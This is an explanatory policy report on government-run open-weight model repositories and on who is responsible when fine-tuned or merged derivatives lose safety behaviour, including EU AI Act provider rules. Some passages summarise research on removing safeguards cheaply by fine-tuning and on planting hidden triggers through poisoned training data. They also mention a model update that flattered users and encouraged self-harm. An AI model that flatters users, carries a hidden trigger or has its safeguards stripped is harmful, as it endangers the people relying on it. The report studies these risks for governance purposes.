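# Public AI model repositories and who is responsible for the safety of models built from them

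## Public model repositories and the people involved in them

A public AI model repository is a collection of downloadable models that a government or a publicly funded consortium hosts or pays for. Each model is a file of numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. A developer trains the model by running it over a huge body of text and adjusting the numbers until it predicts that text well. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computers and change it without further contact with the developer. If anyone may download the file, the model is called open-weight.

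The private company Hugging Face hosts most public AI model files. Over the past two years, governments have started to build or fund their own collections, as much for national self-reliance as for open science. People download these models, train them further, combine them and use the results. Each step can change how a model behaves, sometimes in ways that affect the risk of harm. People disagree about whether responsibility for these changes lies with whoever made them, the original developer, the repository or the public body that provided the funding.

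### Three public collections

India's AIKosh is the clearest example of a state-run repository. A division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology designed and hosts the platform, according to AIKosh's *Terms of Use*. It opened in March 2025 with about 80 models and 300 datasets. By 2 August 2026 it had 329 models, 13,970 datasets and nearly 27,000 registered users, according to Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*, a policy note for the Indian think tank IMPRI. It is mostly a data library, since models make up about one in forty entries.

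Ministries, universities, research groups and companies contribute to AIKosh. Any registered user can download an open model. To upload a model, a user must belong to a registered organisation, and an administrator there and then another at AIKosh must approve the model. BharatGen, a programme supported by India's Department of Science and Technology, contributed a batch of 21 models, according to Digital Watch's *IIT Bombay and BharatGen lead AI push with cultural datasets*.

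AIKosh also lets contributors link a model to the datasets or other models they used to make it. These links are the closest thing the platform has to a record of lineage, meaning which models, adapters and data a derivative came from, but they are voluntary and the platform does not verify them. According to the AIKosh user manual, the upload form includes fields for a model's authors, licence, sector and type, and "Fine-Tuned Model" is one of the types a contributor can choose. The form has no field for which model the contributor fine-tuned or for the results of safety tests, though a contributor can put both in the free-text description.

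According to the manual, a contributor can add a model by importing it from Hugging Face, in which case AIKosh fetches the description and a redirection link. For those entries, it seems that the Indian government runs the catalogue while Hugging Face, an American company, stores the file.

The American case includes a programme for making new models and a separate catalogue. The Department of Energy launched the programme, Genesis Open Models, in August 2026 to produce open-weight models for scientific research. On its portal, the department asks outside organisations for open-weight models with "transparent provenance", scientific data, and teams willing to fine-tune the resulting models for particular fields (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). It uses a selection process to choose which data and training material to accept. The first model is to be Genesis-Science-1, which the department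 is developing with Arcee AI, a US company that makes open-weight models.

Genesis-Science-1 does not appear to be available for download yet, although the launch headline said the U.S. Department of Energy was "unveiling" it. In early September 2026 the portal still described the model in the future tense, and in late November the news list on the department's AI research site showed no release on it. In *About Genesis-Science-1*, the department promises the weights, a technical report and some demonstration material. It has not named a licence, so outsiders cannot yet tell what anyone who modifies the model will be free to do.

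The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a factsheet from April 2026, describes a "secure, searchable repository" of models and agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) for use across the department and its nuclear security agency. Every entry is meant to have a card, which is a structured description. The department's *Transformational AI and Data* explains that the template for model cards covers who developed the model, what data and methods they used to train or fine-tune it, and its provenance, licence and safety considerations. This would be a much better record of a model's lineage than AIKosh's, provided the laboratories fill in the template fully.

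In Europe, public money pays for developing models, and a private company hosts them. Charles University in Prague coordinates the OpenEuroLLM consortium, which has 18 other participants and €20.65 million in EU funding, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's listing, *OpenEuroLLM*. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that the consortium had also received over 10 million hours of processor time on four European public supercomputers, which is a large subsidy in itself.

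In July 2026, the OpenEuroLLM consortium was still training Prelude, one of its models, and planned to reach 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It was already publishing snapshots of the model on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets people use, alter and redistribute the work, including commercially. The consortium intends the snapshots for research and warns on the download page that "no safety alignment or instruction tuning has been applied." A separate European consortium with a similar name, EuroLLM, has finished a model with 22 billion parameters, which is available on Hugging Face according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*.

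Australia's GovAI runs a service that passes government agencies' requests to commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude (*What is the Model Brokerage service?*). The agencies remain responsible for their own guardrails and risk assessments, but they never hold the models' weights, so they cannot alter them and pass them on.

In the other three cases, the models are meant to be modified. AIKosh describes its models as things to "reuse, fine-tune, and validate", the Department of Energy is recruiting fine-tuning teams before its first model exists, and OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists easy access to models "ready to be fine-tuned" among the project's goals. A public body that encourages modification cannot easily claim that it did not foresee later changes, whatever else one concludes about its responsibility.

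### Who does what

Five roles recur in every case:

- The original developer trains the model that others build on. For Prelude, this is the OpenEuroLLM consortium.
- The host runs the repository from which people download the model.
- The funder pays for the training or the hosting, in cash or in computing time.
- The modifier changes a model that someone else made. The changed model is a derivative.
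- The deployer puts a model to use on real people or tasks, as a hospital or a tax office might.

One public body can hold several of these roles. The Indian government, for example, hosts AIKosh and also funds developers. ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) that the government had chosen 20 proposals for new foundation models (large general-purpose models) to support and had approved subsidised computing for 237 projects. According to PIB, the government's press office, the state covers up to a quarter of start-ups' computing costs through a mix of grants and equity, so it can own part of the developer. PIB lists Sarvam AI among the start-ups chosen for support, and Sachdeva names it as an AIKosh contributor. If a ministry used a Sarvam model from AIKosh to answer citizens' questions, the Indian state would be the model's funder, host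 and deployer.

Arcee and the national laboratories divide the work on Genesis-Science-1 differently. Arcee will secure the computing, train the model and release it, while the laboratories will supply data, define the research tasks and judge the results, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). This makes the department close to a co-developer. It is unclear whether the department is also the funder, since Arcee, not the government, is to secure the computing. The laboratories are also likely to deploy the model and will probably modify it.

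### How people change a model

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. As in the original training, a program gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. It repeats this many thousands of times. Because the parameters already work when fine-tuning starts, a small amount of data can have a large effect. But the adjustments are based only on the new data. If that data contains no dangerous requests, nothing in the procedure checks whether the model still refuses them.

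An adapter gets a similar effect without touching the original numbers. Much of a language model consists of large grids of parameters, or matrices. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the modifier freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

Prelude's layers are 4,096 numbers wide, so a square matrix of that width holds about 16.8 million parameters. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many. People can therefore share adapters as small files, separately from the model. An adapter works only when attached to a model, and its effect depends on that model. Users can attach several adapters at once.

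Merging combines the parameters of two or more models by arithmetic, with little or no further training. The models need the same internal layout, and in practice they usually descend from the same original. A common recipe takes the original model's parameters, θ₀, and adds a share of the change that each fine-tune made:

θ = θ₀ + a(θ₁ − θ₀) + b(θ₂ − θ₀)

With a and b both set to one half, this is a plain average. Suppose some parameter is 0.50 in the original, 0.54 after one fine-tune and 0.47 after another. The merged value is 0.505, so most of the first fine-tune's change to that parameter is lost. With billions of parameters, nobody can work out from the arithmetic what the merged model will do, so somebody has to test it. But merging needs no training data and little computing power, so the person doing it may be a hobbyist with no means of testing for medical or chemical risks.

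Developers can also join whole components of different models end to end, which is different from merging. The government platform AIKosh lists a model from the Indian health-technology company Eka Care, built to transcribe English speech in Indian clinics. It combines parts of two foreign models, connecting the half of OpenAI's speech model Whisper that processes audio to the half of Google's medical model MedGemma that produces text.

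Quantisation stores each parameter at lower precision so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Prelude has 9.09 billion parameters at 16 bits each, which comes to 18.19 gigabytes. At 4 bits each it would take a little over 4.5 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop. Because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, quantisation rounds every parameter to the nearest one available. The result is strictly a derivative, with slightly different numbers throughout, though users often think of it as the same model in a smaller package.

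### Safety properties and malware

A safety property is a tested behaviour of a model that matters for harm, such as refusing to help with a dangerous request or having no hidden trigger. A hidden trigger is a phrase or pattern that someone has trained the model to respond to in a harmful way, while it behaves normally otherwise. A test result applies to the particular set of numbers that the tester ran. Once a modifier changes those numbers, the old result may still be good evidence about the new model, but someone has to run experiments to find out.

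Whether a model is free of malware depends on what its file contains. Some formats for storing models can hold program code as well as numbers, and that code can attack the computer that opens the file. Other formats hold only numbers. Scanners can look for malicious code much as they would in any other download, and AIKosh, for one, forbids contributors from uploading viruses and Trojan horses.

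A model's file can be safe when its behavior is not, and vice versa. A file can steal passwords even if the model in it reliably refuses dangerous requests, and a clean file can hold a model that recommends a lethal dose. This mismatch can arise without bad intent. Prelude, for example, comes in a format that stores only numbers, but its developers state that they have done no safety training. When a repository reports "no threats found" beside a model, that result covers only the file, not the advice the model will give.

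### A clinic and its model

This report uses one invented example throughout. A publicly funded European consortium trains a language model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A public research fund pays for the computing. Before release, the consortium tests the model on medical questions and finds that it reliably warns about dangerous combinations of drugs. The consortium then puts the model on a public repository that a government ministry runs.

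A university downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of medical text, one token for every 150,000 in the original training. It checks that the new model scores better on medical examinations and uploads it. A volunteer finds the university's model knowledgeable but stiff, and merges it with another fine-tune of the same original, which a stranger made for friendly conversation. The volunteer tries a few dozen questions, likes the answers and uploads the merged model to the same repository. A clinic downloads it and builds it into an assistant for patients.

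A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the assistant what to take for back pain. It recommends a high dose of ibuprofen, with no warning. The patient takes the ibuprofen and has serious internal bleeding, which the combination of the two drugs can cause.

The consortium's model gave the warning. The university's fine-tuning or the conversational fine-tune may have weakened that behaviour, or the averaging may have destroyed it after both had left it intact. Finding out would require the intermediate models and a record of how the volunteer combined them. No one in the chain meant any harm, but only the consortium ran the test that would have caught the fault.

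### What "responsible" can mean

When people ask who is responsible for the patient's injury, they may be asking about prevention, compliance or compensation.

Prevention concerns what someone should have done before the patient typed the question. The clinic could have tested the assistant on common drug interactions. The volunteer could have rerun the consortium's tests, if the consortium had published them, and the ministry could have asked for results before listing the model. Several parties can have a duty of prevention at once, and the extent of each party's duty depends largely on what it could know and do without too great a burden.

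Compliance means meeting the duties that a law or regulator places on a defined class of people or organisations, such as keeping technical documentation or reporting serious incidents. A regulator can penalise a breach even if no patient is harmed. The volunteer has such a duty only if the law's wording covers them, and it may leave out the person who could most easily have caught the fault.

Compensation concerns who pays the patient, which may not depend on fault. Some legal systems impose strict liability, a duty to pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. A state can also decide to pay injured people from a public fund. The clinic could owe damages even if it satisfied every regulation, while the volunteer could be at fault but have no money to pay them.

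Official documents switch between these meanings without saying so. The Department of Energy is referring to prevention when it writes that "the institution responsible for the work must still design and enforce those controls". AIKosh's terms deal with compensation when they require users to cover the platform's losses from claims over their use of it. In PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the Indian government acknowledges "insufficient clarity" about how liability should fall on developers, deployers and end-users. For the liability of platforms, it points to an existing law, the Information Technology Act of 2000. Neither passage mentions funders, although the Indian state funds some of the models on AIKosh.

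## The view that whoever changes or deploys a model is responsible

On this view, the university, the volunteer and the clinic are responsible for the patient's bleeding because they changed the model or made it available to patients. The consortium, the research fund and the ministry are not responsible, since they did neither.

### Knowledge, control and testing

The developer of an open-weight model cannot know every way people will use it. The consortium could guess that some users would ask medical questions, and it tested for that, but it could not know that a particular clinic would let patients on blood thinners use a friendlier version. The clinic knew this, as well as whether a nurse would read the answers before patients saw them.

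A deployer can be the only party able to notice a problem with the AI systems it uses. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes an imaginary hospital that uses two AI systems from different companies. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and the other uses that score to decide how sensitive the ward's alarms should be. The first company retrains its system on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the second company validated its alarms against the old scores, so they may now work less well even though nobody has changed them. Only the hospital runs both systems and could notice the problem. Schnurr uses the case to ask how responsibility should be divided, and does not assign it to the hospital.

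Control also supports this view. A developer cannot change a copy of its model once someone has downloaded it. But the volunteer could have kept the merged model off the repository, and the clinic could have run the model's output through an ordinary drug-interaction checker before it reached the patient.

Testing is also simpler at the end of the chain. To find the fault, the clinic only needed to ask the finished assistant about warfarin and ibuprofen. It did not need to know whether the fine-tuning or the averaging had destroyed the warning. A pharmacist could probably write a hundred such questions in a day or two. Some clinics may lack the staff for this, but supporters of this view would answer that those clinics should not offer the assistant to patients.

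Making developers answer for every derivative of their models would also discourage sharing. One public model may have thousands of derivatives, and its developer earns nothing from most of them, so the safest course would be to release nothing, or to release only to people it had vetted. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that this would hurt poorer countries most, because they can adapt a downloaded model but cannot train their own. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs.

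Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised channels. The evidence includes the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This supports the claim about sharing only indirectly, because it concerns bans on chips and tools, and a duty on a public consortium to test or document its model is much milder than a ban. It is still unknown how many public developers would stop releasing models because of such a duty.

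The case is also stronger for deployers than for modifiers. The volunteer wanted a friendlier chatbot and knew what had changed in the model, but had no idea that a clinic would use it. The clinic knew the use but may not have known that anyone had merged the model, let alone that the consortium had once tested it for drug warnings. It is quite possible that nobody knows both what changed and what the model is for.

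### AIKosh and the Department of Energy

AIKosh's terms of use come close to a pure version of this view. AIKosh supplies models "as is" and gives no guarantee that they are accurate, secure or free of viruses. Users are "solely and exclusively responsible" for their use of the platform and bear any damage from what they download. Contributors are solely responsible for what they upload, including any link they draw between their model and the one it came from.

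AIKosh requires users to cover its losses from claims (an indemnity). It also excludes its liability for indirect and consequential losses, even those caused by its negligence.

According to its terms, AIKosh "does not actively pre-screen Content". It may refuse or remove a model without notice, such as when other users flag it, but does not promise to. The lack of pre-screening is hard to reconcile with the upload process, in which an AIKosh administrator must approve each model. The administrator may check only the paperwork and not how the model behaves, but the terms don't specify this.

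Suppose the ministry in the clinic example used these terms and the patient sued it. The ministry would ask the clinic to cover its costs, and might also ask the university and the volunteer, since they posted the models. The terms can settle who bears the cost among the platform and its users, but not whether the patient has a claim against the ministry, because the patient never agreed to them. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the person who gave it can pay, and a volunteer may have very little money.

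AIKosh also plays a more active role than "as is" suggests. It offers users an online workspace for building and versioning models, so it may supply the tools for the changes for which it disclaims responsibility. It also takes a licence to make derivative works from uploads in order to run its services, and it would itself be a modifier if it ever made any.

The Genesis programme applies the same view to prevention. The U.S. Department of Energy leaves controls to the institution doing the work, including permissions, evaluations, sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off environment), audit logs and deployment controls. Under the department's plans for Genesis-Science-1, the model's tools will run in sandboxes, and the surrounding system will record every prompt, tool call and code change. People will approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication or the use of resources.

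Most of these controls are outside the model, so they keep working after someone fine-tunes it. A permission system, for example, blocks a forbidden action whatever the model's weights are. That is a good argument for putting the duty on the institution that runs the model. The controls would do less to protect the clinic's patient, because the harm came from an ordinary answer to an ordinary question, which no permission system would block. A national laboratory also has security staff and scientists who can judge a result, while a clinic may have one part-time IT contractor. The department is helping to make the model as well as planning to use it, so here "the institution responsible for the work" can influence both how the model is made and how it is used.

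### Who counts as a provider in the EU

For AI models, the EU AI Act regulates the provider. A provider develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free. A public authority can be a provider. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a model for fun may not count as a provider.

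The Act's model rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test: the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission enforces these rules and bases its enforcement on the guidelines. They cover three situations that matter for public repositories:

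- A developer uploads its model to a repository that someone else hosts. The developer is the provider, and the host is not.
- An organisation has another body build a model, then places it on the market itself. The organisation is the provider. A ministry that commissioned a model and released it under its own name would be in this position. One that only gave a grant apparently would not.
- A consortium has a model developed and releases it. Usually the coordinator is the provider, though sometimes the consortium itself is, depending on the facts. For OpenEuroLLM, this points to Charles University.

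A provider has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results. It must give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from much of this. They do not need to keep the technical documentation, inform companies downstream or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, so a research-only licence does not qualify. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, covering at least its capabilities and limitations. It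 cannot charge for the model, or offer it only on its own website with paid advertising.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce any risks they find and report serious incidents. Providers of other models have no comparable duty to test for safety.

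A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing trained the original, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change, made with the same data, takes more computing on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications exceed the threshold today and calls the rule forward-looking.

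The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more rigidly than the guidelines do, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass the one-third computing threshold. The guidelines allow for a change to be significant even if it used less computing, which a modifier who relied on the FAQ alone might miss.

A modifier who does become a provider has to document only the modification and the new data, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the modifier takes on all the duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. This is the argument from knowledge again, but the Commission applies it only to very large changes.

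Little of this seems to have changed in 2026. In May, the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had the July 2025 text. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in summer 2026, postponed some deadlines, banned apps that make fake nude images and moved AI in machinery under separate rules. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists these and several other amendments, none of which concerns who counts as the provider of a model. But enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

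The Commission has also promised guidelines on how responsibility is divided along the AI value chain, from the original developer to the final user. In June 2026, Schnurr described them as still in preparation. Mayer Brown's summary, from the end of July, covers new guidance on risk classification and transparency but none on the value chain.

### The clinic's model and the one-third threshold

For many language models, the amount of computing used in training is roughly:

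C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four to work out the corrections. For the models in the clinic example, this gives:

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
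| University's fine-tune | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Volunteer's merge | about 6 × 8 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ |

Training the original model took well over 10²³ floating-point operations, so it is very likely a general-purpose model. That is about one-fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The university's fine-tune would have needed about 50,000 times as much computing to reach the one-third threshold, which would have meant training on 5 trillion tokens of medical text instead of 100 million.

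The volunteer trained nothing, because merging is not strictly training. Merging two fine-tunes takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, which a laptop can do in minutes. That is one five-trillionth of the compute threshold in the one-third test, so in practice merging will not make anyone a provider under that test.

The calculation is different for systemic risk. The European Commission decides whether a merged model belongs in that class by including the computing used for the models that were combined. Someone who merged two very large models could therefore exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations while doing almost no computing themselves. The clinic's model would reach only 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh of the threshold, even if the original training were counted twice, once for each fine-tune.

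### Dangerous changes below the threshold

The obvious objection is that a modifier can badly damage a model's safety with very little computing. Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot", citing an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which training on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised a model's safeguards. The amount of computing roughly measures how much someone trained a model, but not what they trained it to do.

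The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy even for generality and capabilities, but prefers it because people can estimate it fairly easily. It also wants to avoid burdening the many people who make small changes. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and a rule that covered every fine-tune would create too much paperwork for the regulator about harmless ones. These reasons reasonably support having a threshold, but they are a weaker argument for basing it on compute alone, since a test for lost safeguards could also be easy to run.

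The underlying legal test also has a gap. It covers generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and the Act applies the term "systemic risk" only to the most advanced models. An 8-billion-parameter model that stops warning about warfarin does not become more general. One could argue that giving correct warnings is a capability, but the guidelines do not discuss the loss of safeguards in a model of this size.

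The Act and the guidelines also leave unclear who is responsible for a model after a small change, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. It suggests that the original provider arguably remains responsible for compliance, even for changes it did not make. If so, the rule meant to spare small modifiers would shift their duties back to the original provider, contrary to the view in this section.

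That reading is doubtful, because the European Commission treats later development as part of the same model only when the provider, or someone acting for it, does the development. When another person modifies the model, "different considerations apply". More likely, nobody has a duty to update the documentation after a small change.

Orrick raises two further uncertainties. The guidelines do not specify whether the computing used for many small changes over time is counted together. Someone who releases a modified model under their own name may also become its provider for that reason alone, as happens with other products in EU law. The university and the volunteer may both have released their models this way. But the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" there is a significant change suggests that the name is not enough. It would also be odd if the one-third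 threshold mattered only to people who kept the original name.

For commercial models, Orrick recommends dealing with the uncertainty by contract. The provider can require customers to report their modifications, allow audits and repay any fines they cause. A public consortium can hardly do this with strangers who download a file, and it could lose the open-source exemption by imposing strict terms. The Commission does, however, allow proportionate licence terms that restrict seriously dangerous uses.

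But a lower threshold alone would not have protected the patient. If the university had counted as a provider and released its model under a suitable open-source licence, it would have needed a copyright policy and a summary of its 100 million tokens of medical text. Neither would have revealed that the drug warnings were gone. Lowering the threshold would make more organisations document their models, but it would not require them to test models below the systemic-risk class.

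### Duties on high-risk systems

Defenders of the Act can reply that its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, whatever model they contain. A model is one component of an AI system, which is the finished product that people use, such as the clinic's assistant with its interface, instructions and filters.

A system can be high-risk because it has a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applicants. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an outside assessment. Those laws include the ones on medical devices, and Mayer Brown confirms that the full high-risk rules still apply to these devices after the Omnibus.

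Under Article 25, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as does someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. This applies regardless of how much computing the change takes. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to filter job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed any of the model's parameters.

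The clinic may be a provider even without Article 25, because it built its own assistant from a downloaded model, and whoever builds a system and puts it into service can be the provider from the start. Article 25 would matter if the clinic had bought a general-purpose assistant and repurposed it to give medical advice.

Either way, the clinic's duties depend on whether its assistant counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. That depends largely on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions and publicity. But according to Mayer Brown, under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and excludes no high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too.

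If the assistant is high-risk, the clinic must manage its risks, document it, provide for human oversight and show that it is accurate and robust. The clinic must also put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. These duties come much closer to what the patient needed, because a clinic that had to show its assistant was accurate would have had a strong reason to test it on questions about warfarin.

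This answers the objection for deployers but much less for modifiers. The university and the volunteer released models and did not build systems, so Article 25 does not apply to them. The article also fits badly when nobody decides to change a system's purpose. Schnurr describes personnel staff who have a general assistant for everyday work and gradually start using it to compare candidates. A clinic receptionist could similarly start asking a general assistant about medicines. Schnurr warns that a low threshold here would turn many ordinary users into providers. The difficulty is real, although CERRE's corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, have an interest in the question and supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.

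The rules are also not yet in force. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would include a medical assistant. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help providers comply, the one on quality management. Mayer Brown explains that the rules cover systems already in service when they take effect only if the systems' design later changes significantly. A clinic that launched its assistant in 2027 and did not change it might never have to comply, although the position of public authorities is less clear.

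Even when the rules apply, the clinic will need help from people further up the chain. Article 25 requires the original provider of a system to give a new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done. The article also requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on what help they will give, and this requirement has no such opt-out. It is hard to see how a consortium could make that agreement when its model reached the clinic through a university and a volunteer it has never heard from.

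## The view that the original developer is responsible

The consortium could not have made an agreement with every clinic that might use its model, but it controlled the release. Before releasing the model, it could change the training data, run more tests or decide to withhold it; it could do nothing afterwards about the copies other people held. Those who hold the original developer responsible think most of the duty falls before release, when one organisation can still act for everyone downstream.

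### What only the original developer can do

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because the model ran on its own servers. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot replace the copies people have downloaded.

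Test results that arrive after release may therefore be too late. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), finished an assessment and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Z.ai could publish a corrected version, but users of the original would not have to switch to it.

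A flaw in the original model can also reach every derivative. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can give a model a hidden trigger, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A university that fine-tunes such a model may inherit the trigger without seeing the documents. The developer could search the training data once, whereas the modifiers of a thousand derivatives would each have to search for the same fault.

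The developer also decides what the model learns. According to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), leaving dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove later. Nobody downstream can add this safeguard without training a new model from scratch. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

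Filtering training data would not have helped the clinic's patient, who needed the model to keep using something it had already learned. Filtering stops a model from learning something in the first place, such as how to make a pathogen.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

The economic form of the argument is that a duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Accidents and precautions both have costs, and society loses least overall if the person with the cheapest effective precaution takes it. That person is often the original developer, because one precaution at the start can save everyone downstream from taking their own.

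Some invented numbers show how this works for the clinic. Suppose a clinic needs two days of a pharmacist's time to write and run its own test of drug warnings. Alternatively, the consortium could spend ten days turning the test it already has into a package that anyone can run, after which each clinic would need only half a day. For N clinics, the total is:

Separate tests: 2N days

Published test: 10 + 0.5N days

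The published test is cheaper once seven clinics use it. With 200 clinics, it takes 110 days of work instead of 400.

The consortium could also have checked whether its drug warnings survive ordinary fine-tuning. A hundred trial fine-tunes the size of the university's would have taken less than 0.1% of the computing used for the original training. If the warnings disappeared in some of them, the consortium could have said so on the download page. Checking the results would also have taken staff time, but probably much less than modifiers would spend if each had to discover the problem separately.

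Neither precaution alone would have protected the patient. The merged model did not exist when the consortium released the original, so the volunteer or the clinic still had to run the test on it. The easiest way to prevent the harm therefore required one party to supply the test and another to run it. The argument supports assigning the consortium a duty, but not sole responsibility.

The case for developer responsibility is much stronger for deliberate misuse than in the clinic example. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to attack a hospital's computers will not run a safety test, however inexpensive it is. The attacker could avoid the harm simply by not attacking, but a new duty on attackers would add little to the criminal law. Among the parties willing to take precautions, the developer can act first and usually knows the model best.

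### How to judge a model before release

The most detailed account of what a developer should do is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. It sets out voluntary guidance for open-weight models whose abilities approach or match those of the best models anywhere.

The developer first considers what a skilled person could turn the model into. A company that keeps its weights private can assess the product as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place, but one that publishes them has to assume that someone will remove the filters and retrain the model. Most users will never do this themselves and will at most use ready-made tricks, but one professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

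The developer attacks its own model to find out what such a team could achieve. Testers fine-tune it on harmful examples, edit its parameters, and try merging and quantising it. Ordinary tests, which only put questions to the model, can show that it is capable of at least some harmful behaviour, but tampering tests give a better idea of how bad the worst case is.

The developer then estimates the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between the model with and without its safeguards. Suppose the model completes 5 of 100 dangerous tasks with its safeguards and 60 without them. The gap is 55 tasks, and the release decision should depend on the model's score without safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger, so they want developers to estimate it before deciding how large a model to train.

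The developer should also compare the stripped model with what people can already get. If another free model completes 58 of the tasks, the new one adds little risk. But small increases in risk can add up, so Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the trend across several releases.

Old test results stop being reliable when the model changes. The framework calls for new tests after any material change to the model's training data, later training, architecture, ability to use tools or method of release. For example, Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves and what it does well. The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that cyber capability developed "faster than we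 expected".

Finally, the developer puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if people strip out the safeguards or retrain the model for harm. The developer releases the weights in full, with documentation and a way for users to report problems.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures. The developer releases the model in stages, gives access only to vetted people, or offers it from its own servers while it decides about the weights.
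- **Red:** The model crosses a red line for a danger such as biological or cyber attacks. The developer suspends or postpones the release and reassesses the model. If a model turns out to be red after release, only defences elsewhere in society can help.

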